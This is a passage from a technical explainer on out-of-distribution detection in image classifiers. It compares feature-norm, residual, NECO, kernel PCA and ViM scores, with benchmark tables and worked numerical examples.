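The vision transformer ViT-B/16 ends with layer normalisation, which rescales every vector to the same spread before applying learned adjustments. This can remove most of the information in the length, so Park and colleagues had to add a projection head and train only that. NAN then had an AUROC of 85.57%, compared with 83.26% for the softmax confidence of the same head and 63.78% for the plain L1 norm.

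A practical advantage of NAN is that it does not require class labels. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without labels, NAN had an FPR95 of 51.08%, compared with 65.01% for a score based on the distance to the nearest training images. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) applies NAN to object detection, where a system locates and labels each object in an image separately. Judging objects one at a time should, in principle, help with the crab on the car.

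### Taking the norm from an earlier block

Measuring the norm in an earlier layer sometimes works better than measuring it in the last layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues found that the last block of layers gave large norms to familiar and unfamiliar images alike, while the block before it separated them well.

A block's output is a stack of maps, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. Yu and colleagues set negative values to zero, compute the L2 norm of each map and average the norms. They choose the block without using any unfamiliar images. They cut each training image into a three-by-three grid and shuffle the pieces, which destroys the objects but keeps much of the fine detail, then pick the block with the largest average ratio of the original image's norm to the shuffled image's norm.

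The table lists their average AUROC in percent. The CIFAR-10 networks were tested on six sets of unfamiliar images, and the ImageNet networks on the four sets from Park and colleagues' main test.

| Network | Training set | Chosen block | Softmax confidence | Energy | Norm of chosen block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Second from last | 91.91 | 94.10 | 94.36 |
| WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-10 | Second from last | 91.84 | 91.99 | 97.33 |
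| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | Third from last | 88.73 | 91.67 | 91.18 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Second from last | 81.99 | 86.17 | 91.59 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | Last | 81.21 | 88.12 | 94.08 |
| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet | Last | 81.57 | 87.46 | 90.34 |

The norm beat softmax confidence on all six networks, and on VGG16 it cut FPR95 from 68.78% to 27.55%. The procedure selected the last block for two of the three ImageNet networks, so using an earlier block does not always help.

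The results differ widely between test sets, which the averages don't show. On the ResNet-18, the norm's AUROC for house numbers was 98.65%, compared with 92.20% for softmax confidence. For scene photographs from Places365, the norm's AUROC was only 84.62%, compared with 88.42% for confidence. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the visual complexity of the images. A house number has few edges and little texture, so it activates few units in most of the network. A detailed scene activates the early blocks strongly, and its norm falls only in deeper blocks that respond to whole objects. If they are right, the norm partly measures visual complexity. They also found low norms for some low-quality ImageNet images, although these were in-distribution.

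The order of operations inside a block also affects how well the norm detects out-of-distribution inputs. An ordinary ResNet-18 applies batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages from the training data, after each convolution. When Yu and colleagues moved it and the ReLU ahead of the convolution, the norm's average AUROC rose from 94.36% to 95.92%, and its AUROC on Places365 rose from 84.62% to 90.76%.

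### Combining length with direction

A norm contains no information about which class the features point towards. In the four-feature example, the unfamiliar vector (4, 0, 4, 1) is longer than the familiar one, but its cosine with the weights of the predicted class is 0.14, compared with 0.81 for the familiar vector. A score that used both length and direction could distinguish them.

The logits already multiply the length of the feature vector by a term that depends on its direction. Yu and colleagues kept the directions but replaced the length of the final feature vector with the norm from the chosen block. On the ResNet-18, this raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 91.91% to 94.66% and the AUROC of the energy score from 94.10% to 96.69%. Both results are better than the 94.36% that the chosen norm achieved alone.

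NCI, the score from Liu and Qin's work on neural collapse, adds the two quantities instead. One term measures how well the feature vector, measured from the centre of the training features, aligns with the weights of the predicted class. The other is the norm multiplied by a constant the user has to choose. Because the terms are separate, the user can limit how far a long vector makes up for poor alignment. However, NCI still relies on unfamiliar images having shorter vectors. If their vectors are longer, the norm term counteracts the alignment term.

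### Normalising features during training

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2024) argue in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* that ordinary training tends to make the length of the feature vector uninformative. Under complete neural collapse, the feature vectors of all training images would have the same length, measured from the vectors' common centre, so length would contain no information about the individual image.

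Vector length is a poor score if unfamiliar images get about the same length as familiar ones. Equal lengths among familiar images alone would help detection, since a shorter vector would be easier to notice. Haas and colleagues report that familiar images have longer vectors in ordinary networks, but the difference is too small for length to be a competitive score.

The method takes two lines of code. During training, the network divides each feature vector by its L2 norm before passing it to the final layer, so the classifier uses only its direction. At test time, the length before this division is the score. No score computed from the logits could recover the length, because the division removes it before the final layer.

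Haas and colleagues give a geometric explanation for why the length would reflect familiarity even though the loss ignores it. Changing only the length doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the feature vector, and a perpendicular step always makes a vector longer. By Pythagoras' theorem, a perpendicular step of 2 changes a vector's length from 10 to √104, or about 10.2. Features that training moves a lot therefore become long.

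Training changes the features only indirectly, by changing the weights, so this is an approximation. Haas and colleagues expect weight updates to favour patterns that many training images share, so new images with those patterns would have long feature vectors. In their experiment, the CIFAR-10 test images whose features changed most during training also had the longest vectors at the end. They do not expect this link to hold for every network or dataset.

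A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs (passes through the training data) had an AUROC of 97.4% on house numbers and 88.7% on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs reached 98.6% and 90.4%. Softmax confidence already averages about 88% on images that look similar to CIFAR-10 (near-OOD), so the gain there is probably much smaller than on house numbers. Regmi and colleagues proposed the same method at about the same time, under the name T2FNorm.

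Haas and colleagues criticise Park and colleagues for relying on very long training (800 epochs for the ResNet-18) and an added projection head. But the two approaches overlap, because Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks with a projection head also normalise the head's output before computing the logits. If the layer just before this step has no constant term, scaling the head's hidden features leaves the logits unchanged, so the argument about perpendicular steps applies to those features too. Some of the evidence for Park and colleagues' theory of ordinary classifiers may therefore reflect normalisation during training.

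### When unfamiliar photographs have longer features

Most people who need a detector start from a network that someone else has trained. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared feature norms in several such ImageNet networks. Unfamiliar photographs from NINCO tended to have longer feature vectors than ImageNet photographs, while noise images had fairly short vectors in most networks.

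If most pairs of images follow this pattern, the norm has an AUROC below 50% on NINCO and would do better with its sign reversed. The unreversed norm could still detect noise and blank images. The familiarity hypothesis easily explains why blank images have short vectors, since they contain nothing to detect. It is harder to reconcile with NINCO, unless the unknown objects also contain many of the features the network has learned.

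Pretraining on a larger collection of images could teach a network such patterns. But Müller and Hein found the same tendency in networks without extra pretraining, so this cannot be the full explanation. There were also exceptions, such as SwinV2-B, a vision transformer in which a large share of the NINCO images had comparatively short vectors.

Length also varied widely among familiar images. In SwinV2-B, some ImageNet classes had much longer vectors on average than others, so a single threshold on the norm would mostly reject images from classes with short vectors. This variation also distorts the Mahalanobis distance and affects the residual, which grows in proportion to the vector's length if its direction stays the same.

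The training recipe appears to control much of this behaviour. Müller and Hein compared two ViT-B/16 networks that started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the final stage of training, including its learning rate and image alterations. Feature lengths varied strongly in the more accurate network and were nearly constant in the other. Cross-entropy allows such differences because it constrains only the logits of the training images. It does not penalize long feature vectors for other images, and any length in the null space of the final layer has no effect on the logits.

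Energy scores on ResNet-50 networks fit this explanation. On the standard network in Yu and colleagues' comparison, energy had a lower FPR95 than softmax confidence, 58.41% against 66.95%. On the ResNet-50 that Müller and Hein tested, energy's average FPR95 over the five ImageNet test sets of the OpenOOD benchmark was 95.9%, against 72.0% for softmax confidence. Those five sets include iNaturalist and Textures, which Yu and colleagues also used. Accepting 95% of all images at random would have done slightly better than energy did there. Energy rises with the length of the feature vector when the largest logit is positive, so long vectors for unfamiliar images could have caused this failure, but these figures do not prove it.

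The choice of test images may explain part of the disagreement with earlier work. Park et al. and Yu et al. got their good ImageNet results on plants, scenes and textures, while NINCO contains objects that are harder for detectors to separate from the ImageNet classes.

Normalisation during training may reconcile the results. It means the network doesn't have to use length to classify, and in the experiments of Haas and colleagues, length then reflected how familiar an input was. An ordinary network lacks this mechanism, and Müller and Hein conclude that norm-based scores may need special training. Yu and colleagues' shuffled images can help to choose a block in an existing network, but they cannot show that the norm will work on photographs of intact, unknown objects.

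## The residual outside the principal subspace as a score

The Residual score measures only the length of the part of a feature vector that lies outside the directions training images usually occupy. The longer this part is, the stronger the evidence that the image is unfamiliar. On one ImageNet network, the score was much better than softmax confidence at detecting close-ups of textures and much worse at detecting plants. Lengthening a feature vector makes an image more familiar according to the feature norm but less familiar according to the Residual score.

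### Computing the residual

Wang and colleagues compute the score in four steps. An engineer needs to run the first three only once, on the training images.

1. Move the origin of the feature space to o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b, so that each feature vector x becomes x′ = x − o.
2. Stack the shifted training features as the rows of a matrix X and find the eigenvectors of XᵀX. The D eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace.
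3. Put the other N − D eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix R.
4. For a new image, project the shifted features onto those columns and take the length of the result:

Residual(x) = ‖RRᵀx′‖

The shift removes the constants from the final layer, so that each logit is the inner product of x′ with a class's weights. Suppose a network has class weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and constants −1 and −2. The new origin is (1, 2, 0), and the feature vector (4, 3, 1) becomes (3, 1, 1), whose first two entries are the logits. With more classes than features, as in ViT-B/16, a single shift usually cannot cancel every constant, so the formula gives the closest fit.

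For BiT, whose features have 2,048 dimensions, Wang and colleagues estimated the subspace from 200,000 training images and kept 1,000 directions, so the residual is measured in the other 1,048.

Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020) used an earlier version of this score in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*. They compressed feature vectors into a subspace and modelled how familiar images are distributed there, but noticed that compression can place an unfamiliar vector among the familiar ones. If the familiar features lie on the diagonal, for example, (4, 2) and (3, 3) both compress to (3, 3). They therefore also measured the distance between the original vector and the compressed vector mapped back to the full space, which they called the reconstruction error. With ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), this distance is the length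 of the residual, usually with the training mean as the origin. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the square of this error, which ranks images in the same order.

### Why familiar features fill few directions

Neural collapse is one reason to expect a small principal subspace. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, chose subspaces that kept about 90% of the signal in the training features. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, they used 9 of its 512 directions, the number that would remain after complete collapse. They used 49 for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, and 256 of 2,048 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

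The loss depends only on the training images, so it neither confines the features of unfamiliar images to these directions nor pushes them outside the subspace. The same layers process every image, so if the last layer could produce output in only nine directions, every image would have a residual of zero. The score works only if the network can still produce features outside the subspace and does so for unfamiliar images. Both conditions depend on the network and the images, so experiments are needed to check them.

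### The principal subspace and the span of the class weights

The principal subspace contains the directions in which features of the training data vary most. It is easy to confuse with the span of the classifier's class weights, which contains the directions that can change a logit. The null space contains every direction orthogonal to that span.

NuSA, the null-space score of Cook and colleagues, is the length of a feature vector's projection onto the span of the weights, divided by the vector's total length:

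NuSA(x) = ‖projection of x onto the weight span‖ / ‖x‖

A low value means that much of the vector lies in the null space, which counts as evidence that the image is unfamiliar. NECO, from Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, has the same form but uses the principal subspace:

NECO(x) = ‖projection of x onto the principal subspace‖ / ‖x‖

The choice of subspace can matter a lot. Suppose the class weights are again (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), but without constants. Familiar images vary widely in the first and third features, but their second feature is always zero. The principal subspace then covers the first and third features, while the weights span the first and second.

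| Feature vector | Residual | NuSA | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| (3, 0, 4) | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

No familiar image has a second feature of 4, so (3, 4, 0) is the unusual vector. Residual and NECO both rank it as less familiar than (3, 0, 4), but NuSA incorrectly ranks it as more familiar. The null space helps with detection only if the feature vectors of familiar images have small components in it, and NuSA does not use the training data to test this.

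On BiT, the null space was nearly as useful as the space outside the principal subspace. On Textures, Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.50% for NuSA, which uses the null space, and 97.66% for Residual. Residual also did better on iNaturalist.

Under neural collapse, the two subspaces converge because each class's weights align with its mean. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measured the mismatch between weights and means on a scale where zero is perfect alignment. Their VGG-13 networks, which are convolutional and trained from scratch, scored between 0.03 and 0.13, while their fine-tuned vision transformers scored between 0.85 and 1.27. The choice between NuSA and NECO should therefore matter less for networks like VGG-13 than for the fine-tuned transformers.

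Results on ResNet-18, another convolutional network, fit this expectation. Ben Ammar and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 and found an average AUROC of 90.71% for NuSA and 91.27% for NECO. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 79.38% and 79.42%.

### NECO's assumption about unfamiliar images

NECO needs unfamiliar features to lie mostly outside the principal subspace. Ben Ammar and colleagues argue that training brings this about, and propose it as a fifth property of neural collapse. As training continues, the mean feature vector of an unfamiliar dataset should become perpendicular to the mean of every training class:

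cos(mean of class c, mean of unfamiliar features) → 0, for every class c

The tests used a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers as the out-of-distribution datasets. The average size of the cosines fell during training and stayed low.

They also proved that if this property holds, each class collapses, and the class means spread out symmetrically, then there is a small principal subspace for which NECO is zero at the unfamiliar mean and above zero for every familiar image whose features are not all zero.

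The theorem describes the average unfamiliar feature vector, but a detector must score each image separately. In the small example, the unfamiliar vectors (3, 4, 0) and (−3, 4, 0) each have a NECO of 0.6, but their average, (0, 4, 0), has a NECO of zero because their components inside the subspace cancel. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge this gap and fill it by hypothesizing that the unfamiliar features form their own cluster at right angles to the familiar classes.

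Features in a ReLU network cannot be negative, so this kind of cancellation is impossible. For the unfamiliar mean to be exactly perpendicular to a class mean, every unit that is active in the class mean would have to be zero for every unfamiliar image. That is unlikely in a network that confidently labels house numbers as animals or vehicles, so the property can probably hold only approximately.

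For vision transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply NECO by the maximum logit because they found that the ratio needs calibrating, so their results reflect both the geometry and the logit. Averaged over five test sets, the product had an AUROC of 94.05% on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, against 92.99% for the maximum logit alone. On SwinV2, the figures were 80.56% and 76.75%, so the ratio added between one and four points. They report that NECO did less well on DeiT, and suggest that this may be because DeiT is trained in an unusual way, partly by imitating another network.

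### Results on BiT

Wang and colleagues compared the Residual score with softmax confidence on BiT without retraining it. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 in percent, and the average residual length in each test set.

| Test set | Average residual | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, Residual | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 8.16 | 79.80 | 97.66 | 76.65 | 11.16 |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 57.12 | 81.57 | 96.85 | 65.50 |
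| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 84.16 | 80.58 | 73.72 | 67.85 |
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 87.92 | 76.76 | 64.09 | 80.41 |

Residual averaged an AUROC of 84.14%, against 77.25% for softmax confidence, but this lead depends on the choice of test sets. ImageNet-O puts softmax confidence at a disadvantage from the start, and the images in Textures differ obviously from photographs of objects. On the other two sets, softmax confidence averaged 86.04% and Residual 78.67%.

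On OpenImage-O, Residual has a worse AUROC than softmax confidence but a better FPR95. Some of the dataset's images have longer residuals than nearly all in-distribution images, so a strict threshold catches them. Residual ranks the remaining images less well than confidence does.

Wang and colleagues connect the weak result on iNaturalist with its small residuals. The link is real but explains little, because the residual is the score itself, so a test set with small residuals will almost inevitably be hard for this method. It leaves open why photographs of unknown plants produce such small residuals. One plausible answer is that leaves, petals and blurred greenery also appear in many ImageNet photographs, so the network represents them with directions it already uses.

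Their other explanation is that the residual contains no information about classes. Suppose two classes have mean features (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0), both in the principal subspace. An image with features (5, 5, 0) belongs to neither class, but its residual is zero. The logits would at least show that no class stands out. Telling an unknown plant from a known one may depend on such fine distinctions, which the residual discards.

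The same pattern appeared on RepVGG, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Residual clearly beat softmax confidence on Textures (93.05% against 78.58%) and ImageNet-O, but lost to it by one to three points on iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. On ViT-B/16, Residual beat softmax confidence on all four sets, averaging 92.93% against 89.40%, but the energy score beat Residual on all four, averaging 94.90%.

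Residual can beat softmax confidence on one network and lose to it on a similar one. On the Swin transformer that Wang and colleagues tested, Residual averaged 92.88% and confidence 87.57%. On the SwinV2 that Ben Ammar and colleagues tested, Residual averaged 73.47% and confidence 78.75%. Some of the test sets differed, but the uneven feature lengths that Müller and Hein found in a SwinV2 network may also have contributed.

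### The conflict with feature length

Guan and colleagues expected familiar images to have small reconstruction errors and unfamiliar images to have large ones. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the two distributions overlapped heavily instead. To find out why, they split the error into two factors:

residual = (length of the feature vector) × sin θ

θ is the angle between the feature vector and the principal subspace, with both measured from the training mean.

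A familiar image whose feature vector has length 10 and sin θ = 0.3 has a residual of 3. An unfamiliar image whose vector has length 5 and sin θ = 0.6 also has a residual of 3, because its larger angle from the subspace is cancelled by its shorter length. Dividing each residual by the vector's length gives 0.3 and 0.6, which separates the two images.

In the ResNet-50, Guan and colleagues found that the angles tended to be larger and the vectors shorter on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures than on ImageNet. They also estimated the average squared length by fitting a skewed bell curve to each feature. The average was at least 393 for ImageNet, and at most 370 for iNaturalist, 335 for SUN, 334 for Places and 388 for Textures.

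A score that uses only the angle should therefore do better, and ResNet-18 offers a test. If NECO and Residual use the same subspace and origin, they are linked by Pythagoras' theorem:

NECO² + (Residual / ‖x‖)² = 1

NECO then ranks images exactly as the residual does after division by length. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, Ben Ammar and colleagues report these AUROC figures in percent:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
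|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 75.35 | 77.30 |
| Residual | 45.99 | 72.52 |
| NECO | 70.26 | 88.57 |

On CIFAR-10, Residual did worse than guessing. The ratio scored 24 points higher but still did worse than softmax confidence, which suggests that length was only part of the problem when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. The comparison between Residual and the ratio is only approximate if they used subspaces of different sizes.

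Dividing the residual by the feature vector's length will not help every network. Müller and Hein found that some networks produce longer vectors for unfamiliar photographs. In those networks, length and angle both raise an unfamiliar image's residual, so dividing by length would discard useful evidence.

### Dividing the reconstruction error by length

Guan and colleagues divided the reconstruction error by the length of the original feature vector. They called the result r and found that it separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than the plain error did, though still weakly. They therefore used it to adjust other scores:

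adjusted energy = (1 − r) × energy

An energy of 10 becomes 7 if r is 0.3, and 4 if r is 0.6. On the ResNet-50, this raised the average AUROC of the energy score from 86.17% to 88.81% and lowered its FPR95 from 58.41% to 49.50%. Much of the improvement came from Textures, where FPR95 fell from 53.72% to 29.33%. On Places, FPR95 barely changed, from 64.92% to 64.13%.

The best result came from adding ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before the network computes its logits. The adjustment raised the average AUROC of Energy with ReAct from 92.95% to 95.78%.

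Gains on the CIFAR datasets were less consistent. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the adjustment lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 68.13% to 57.21%. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 rose slightly, from 24.71% to 25.19%, although AUROC improved by a point.

### Normalisation and kernel PCA

In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) divided every feature vector by its length before finding the principal subspace, so the reconstruction error depends only on the direction of the original vector. They then replaced the flat subspace with a curved one.

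A flat subspace contains many points that are far from any training image. If one class lies near (1, 0) and another near (0, 1), the subspace that holds both also holds (0.71, 0.71), halfway between them. Kernel PCA can give that point a large reconstruction error. It describes each image by its similarity to other images and looks for principal components in the new description. Fang and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls with distance:

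k(z₁, z₂) = exp(−γ‖z₁ − z₂‖²)

With γ = 3, the halfway point has a similarity of only 0.17 to each class. An image with little similarity to any training image is hard to reconstruct from components that describe the training set.

An exact calculation would compare all 1.28 million ImageNet training images with one another. Fang and colleagues avoided this with random Fourier features, which replace each vector z with 4,096 numbers of the form

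√(2/M) cos(ωᵢ · z + uᵢ)

where M is 4,096 and the ωᵢ and uᵢ are random. The inner product of two such lists approximates the Gaussian similarity of the original vectors, so ordinary PCA on the lists approximates kernel PCA.

A follow-up paper, *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), described each image by its similarity to 2,048 selected training images, called landmarks. The table shows results for a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The first five columns give AUROC and the last gives average FPR95, all in percent.

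| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 87.74 | 80.86 | 79.76 | 79.61 | 81.99 | 66.95 |
| Energy | 89.95 | 85.89 | 82.86 | 85.99 | 86.17 | 58.41 |
| PCA error | 52.01 | 44.86 | 45.19 | 87.77 | 57.46 | 84.41 |
| PCA error after normalisation | 83.41 | 79.93 | 73.83 | 98.29 | 83.86 | 58.40 |
| Kernel PCA, random features | 89.32 | 83.74 | 78.91 | 98.14 | 87.53 | 48.60 |
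| Kernel PCA, landmarks | 91.18 | 90.20 | 85.30 | 97.41 | 91.02 | 38.15 |

Normalisation alone raised the average AUROC by 26 points, but the normalised error still did worse than softmax confidence on every set except Textures. Textures was also the only set on which the plain PCA error worked, which fits Guan and colleagues' estimate that its feature vectors are nearly as long as ImageNet's.

Kernel PCA with landmarks beat both softmax confidence and energy on all four sets. It needs normalisation first. With random features and no normalisation, the Gaussian kernel averaged 50.60%, about the same as guessing.

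Fang and colleagues attribute the failure of plain PCA partly to its centring step. PCA subtracts the mean of the training features from every vector, but the features of unfamiliar images have a different mean. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a difference between the means either lies within the subspace, where it does not affect the residual, or extends outside it, where it increases the average squared residual of unfamiliar images. The results on SUN and Places suggest that unfamiliar images have smaller residuals on average, which would require their features to vary less in the discarded directions. This agrees with Guan and colleagues, who found lower variance in the unfamiliar features.

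The choice of landmarks accounts for the improvement over random features. Landmarks chosen uniformly at random did about as well as random features, with an average AUROC of 87.17%. Fang and colleagues got 91.02% by choosing the training images with the lowest energy scores, and only 83.79% by choosing those with the highest. They argue that low-energy images lie near the edge of the familiar region, where random selection leaves gaps. The selection uses the logits, so the best version is not purely a feature score.

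The parameter γ, which sets the kernel's width, is hard to choose in practice. If γ is very small, kernel PCA behaves like ordinary PCA. If it is very large, every image is dissimilar to every other. Fang and colleagues found that γ needs careful tuning, especially with landmarks, and an engineer without examples of unfamiliar images has no direct way to check the choice.

The advantage also shrank on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, where kernel PCA with landmarks averaged 88.92%, compared with 87.94% for energy, and had a slightly worse FPR95.

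### Other layers and separate subspaces for each class

All of these scores use the last feature vector, although a subspace can describe any layer. Fang and colleagues applied the landmark method to the output of each of the ResNet-50's four blocks, and the average AUROC from the first block to the last was 67.86%, 68.26%, 80.53% and 91.02%. Yu and colleagues sometimes found the norm more useful in an earlier block, but in Fang and colleagues' test the reconstruction error worked best in the last. Combining layers could still help, because an early layer could catch images that the last one misses.

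The residual also treats all discarded directions alike. Suppose familiar images typically vary by 1 along one discarded direction and by 0.1 along another. A deviation of 0.5 is ordinary in the first direction and five times the usual size in the second, but it adds the same amount to the residual in both cases. Dividing each component by its usual variation would correct this. The Mahalanobis distance does this for every direction, including those inside the principal subspace.

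The residual from a single subspace does not take class into account, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested a version that does. They fitted a separate subspace to the training images of each class, centred on that class's mean, and measured a new image's error in the subspace of its predicted class. The vector (5, 5, 0), halfway between two classes, then has a large error unless the predicted class varies in the direction from its mean to that vector.

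Separate subspaces improved AUGRC over a single shared subspace in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on vision transformers. AUGRC averages the risk of accepting a wrong prediction across all possible thresholds. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also ranked 22 scores and identified those statistically tied for best. On fine-tuned vision transformers, reconstruction and residual scores were among the best at every degree of unfamiliarity. On VGG-13, they were rarely among the best; energy and maximum logit led when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training data, and other feature scores led when the images were more different.

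This is the opposite of what one would expect from neural collapse. VGG-13 was much closer to collapse than the vision transformers, so its features for familiar images should have filled fewer directions and left more directions for the residual. Its final layers may have mapped unfamiliar images into those same few directions. The vision transformers were pretrained on other images before fine-tuning, and may have kept directions for things absent from the new training classes. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because the two groups of networks differed in both architecture and pretraining.

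## Joining the residual to the logits

The residual and the logits miss different images. An image halfway between two known classes can have no residual, while an image with a very unusual residual can have ordinary logits. Virtual-logit Matching (ViM), by Wang and colleagues, combines the two by turning the residual into the logit of an imaginary extra class for unfamiliar images. The score is the softmax probability of that class. In their tests, ViM nearly always did better than the residual or the logits alone, but later tests on other images were less favourable.

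### The residual as an extra logit

Softmax works with exponentials, so it is very sensitive to scale. If residuals were around 0.1 and the largest logits around 15, an extra class with the raw residual as its logit would get almost no probability for any image. ViM therefore multiplies the residual by a constant, α, which an engineer computes once from training images:

α = (mean largest logit) / (mean residual)

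The result, α times the residual, is the virtual logit. For an image with residual r and logits lᵢ, the score is

ViM = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σᵢ exp(lᵢ))

A higher value means a less familiar image, the reverse of softmax confidence.

The two images from the small network with two classes and three features have feature vectors (4, 1, 1) and (4, 1, 2). Both have logits of 4 and 1 and a softmax confidence of 0.953. If the principal subspace covers the first two features, the residuals are 1 and 2. If training images also have an average largest logit of 4 and an average residual of 1, then α is 4 and the virtual logits are 4 and 8. ViM gives the first image a score of 0.49 and the second 0.98, although no score computed from their logits alone could distinguish them.

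The softmax step does not affect the ranking. Rearranging the formula gives

log(ViM / (1 − ViM)) = αr − log Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)

The last term is the energy score. The left side rises whenever ViM rises, so ranking images by ViM is the same as ranking them by α times the residual, minus the energy. This difference is −0.05 for the first image and 3.95 for the second. With α at 4, an extra 0.25 of residual cancels one extra point of energy.

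This form also shows how ViM handles the length of the feature vector. A longer vector tends to make an image look more familiar under the energy score but less familiar under the residual. When the vector is measured from the shifted origin, doubling it doubles the residual and every logit. For the second image, the difference grows from 3.95 to 8.00. For an image with features (4, 1, 0.5), it falls from −2.05 to −4.00. A longer vector therefore makes an image look less familiar if its virtual logit is large, and more familiar if its virtual logit is small.

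### Choosing α and the size of the subspace

Wang and colleagues chose α to give the residual and the logits about equal importance, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar images a detector will meet. They tested this choice on BiT and ViT-B/16 by multiplying α by various factors. A larger α gives the residual more weight relative to the logits. The original value worked best overall. Other values improved detection on some test sets, but it was hard to improve all of them at once.

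Matching the averages does not guarantee equal influence, because a ranking depends on how much each term varies. If residuals range from 9.9 to 10.1 and largest logits from 5 to 15, with both averaging 10, then α is 1, and the residual can change the score by only 0.2, while the logits can change it by about 10.

The other choice is D, the number of directions in the principal subspace. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 directions, the number of ImageNet classes, for networks with more than 1,500 features. They used 512 for smaller networks. If a network has fewer features than classes, they suggest setting D between one third and two thirds of the number of features. On BiT and ViT-B/16, performance changed little over a wide range of D.

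These defaults do not suit every network. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so a 512-dimensional subspace would leave no residual. Published results for ViM on this network differ greatly. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, Yang and colleagues report an AUROC of 84.8%, while Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, report 62.1%. The two groups' results for energy alone are close, at 83.5% and 81.1%, so most of the disagreement must come from the residual or its weight, though it could reflect the choice of D or differences between the two trained networks.

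### The results from 2022

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on six ImageNet classifiers without retraining them. The unfamiliar images came from OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. The table gives percentages averaged over these four sets.

| Network | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy | AUROC, Residual | AUROC, ViM | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.25 | 78.48 | 84.14 | 90.91 | 77.83 | 41.46 |
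| ViT-B/16 | 89.40 | 94.90 | 92.93 | 96.23 | 41.65 | 18.07 |
| RepVGG | 78.10 | 76.38 | 84.19 | 87.81 | 70.55 | 50.50 |
| ResNet-50d | 77.99 | 71.08 | 87.01 | 89.22 | 67.96 | 52.61 |
| Swin | 87.57 | 87.77 | 92.88 | 94.11 | 43.44 | 31.04 |
| DeiT | 79.48 | 72.80 | 84.15 | 85.25 | 66.43 | 69.95 |

ViM had the best average AUROC of the nine methods on every network. It also beat both of the scores it combines, Residual and energy, in 23 of the 24 combinations of network and test set. The exception was ResNet-50d on ImageNet-O, where energy's AUROC was 53.95%, close to chance, and adding it to the Residual score lowered the AUROC from 81.15% to 81.02%.

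Part of ViM's lead over softmax confidence comes from ImageNet-O, where confidence starts at a disadvantage. Without that dataset, the lead on the BiT model shrinks from 13.7 points to 9.3, which is still large.

On iNaturalist, ViM came third on BiT with an AUROC of 89.30%, behind the feature-capping method ReAct (91.45%) and KL Matching (92.95%), which compares an image's class probabilities with the typical pattern for each class. The residuals of these plant photographs are small, but they still helped. Energy alone had an AUROC of 84.47% and the Residual score alone 76.76%, so ViM, which combines them, improved on Energy by almost five points.

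The improvement on ViT-B/16 was smaller because energy was already good. Mahalanobis distance averaged 96.02% there, almost the same as ViM, and did slightly better than ViM on iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. But with the feature vectors already computed, Wang and colleagues' implementation of Mahalanobis distance took 2,135 seconds to score OpenImage-O, while ViM took 1.5 seconds.

DeiT is the one network on which ViM improved AUROC but worsened FPR95. Its FPR95 was worse than that of softmax confidence on all four test sets, most of all on Textures (73.02% against 64.48%). The Residual score alone averaged even worse, at 74.13%. This is probably because a small share of ordinary ImageNet photographs have long residuals in this network. To accept 95% of familiar images, the detector must then use a lenient threshold that also admits many unfamiliar ones. Softmax confidence would have been the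 better choice on DeiT for someone who needs a working threshold.

### Using the direction of the remainder

ViM reduces the residual to its length. *MaRS* (2026) tested this simplification on microscope images. Fewer than a third of the directions held more than 90% of the variance in the familiar images' residuals. Relative to familiar images, unfamiliar ones deviated 1.64 times as much in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. Dividing the residual's component in each direction by its usual variation therefore detected unfamiliar images better than the unscaled length did.

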